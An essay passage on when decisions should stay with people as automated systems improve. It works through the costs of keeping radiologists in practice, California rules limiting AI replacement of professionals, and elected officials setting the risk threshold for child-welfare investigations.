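Suppose a hospital reads 100,000 X-rays a year with the program that is right 90 percent of the time. Its doctors are right 80 percent of the time if they stay in practice and 60 percent if they do not. To keep them in practice, the hospital lets them read 5 percent of the images without the program. On those 5,000 images, the doctors make 1,000 mistakes a year, 500 more than the program would have made.

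The hospital benefits from keeping its doctors in practice only when the program is unavailable. During a three-month failure, the doctors have to read 25,000 images, and they make 5,000 mistakes if they are in practice and 10,000 if they are not. Ten years of practice causes 5,000 extra mistakes, so the hospital breaks even if it expects one such failure every ten years. With a program that is right 99 percent of the time, practice causes 950 extra mistakes a year, and the failure would have to last almost six months for the hospital to break even. Better machines thus make this kind of practice harder to justify, just as they increase the harm from switching off.

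In this case, though, the hospital can avoid most of the loss by having doctors write down their own readings before they see the program's, while still treating patients according to the program's answers. At three minutes an image, this takes 250 hours of doctors' time a year and adds no mistakes. It also shows doctors how often they disagree with the program. But they may read less carefully when their answers won't count, and nobody has shown that reading 5 percent of the images is enough. If the hospital has 20 doctors, each would read only about one image per working day.

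Practice makes decisions less accurate when people can learn only by carrying out their own decision in place of the machine's. For example, a manager cannot practise negotiating with a supplier by writing down what she would have said while a program makes the deal.

### Which decisions to reserve for people

The 500 patients would suffer extra mistakes to keep doctors in practice, and they might reasonably object. A right to refuse is easy to defend when the person refusing bears the risk, as when a patient declines an operation that a program recommends, but much harder when the risk falls on others. If self-driving cars killed far fewer people than human drivers, anyone who insisted on driving would endanger other people for the sake of her own independence.

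Some existing rules are open to this objection. One of California's new laws bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* reports that lawyers in the state may not fully hand over core legal work such as drafting briefs. These rules keep professionals in practice and make sure someone is responsible. They also protect professionals' incomes, and if machines become clearly better at a task, patients and clients will get worse results because of the rules.

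Governments could instead reserve for people only the questions that accuracy cannot settle. Staff at the Allegheny County hotline have to choose between missing some children in danger and sending investigators to families who have done nothing wrong. If missing a child does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary investigation, they should investigate whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. If it does five times as much harm, the threshold is 1 in 6, or about 17 percent. A program may predict the risk better than anyone, but its data can't determine the right ratio, which depends on how people value children's safety and families' privacy. Elected officials could set the ratio without losing accuracy, because their choice doesn't change the program's predictions.

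This only partly answers the objection about third parties. Officials may choose a ratio that is unfair to poor families, who appear in public records more often, and those families would still need a court to turn to. Values are also hard to separate from facts, because whoever decided what the program should count as danger has already made a value judgment. Officials who set only the ratio may never notice that judgment.

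They may also ask an AI system which ratio to choose, as the councillor in Porto Alegre asked ChatGPT to write a law. A county could make this less likely by having its council vote in public, after hearing how many investigations and missed children to expect at each threshold. The council would still rely on the program for those estimates, so someone would have to check the estimates against what happened to families in earlier years.
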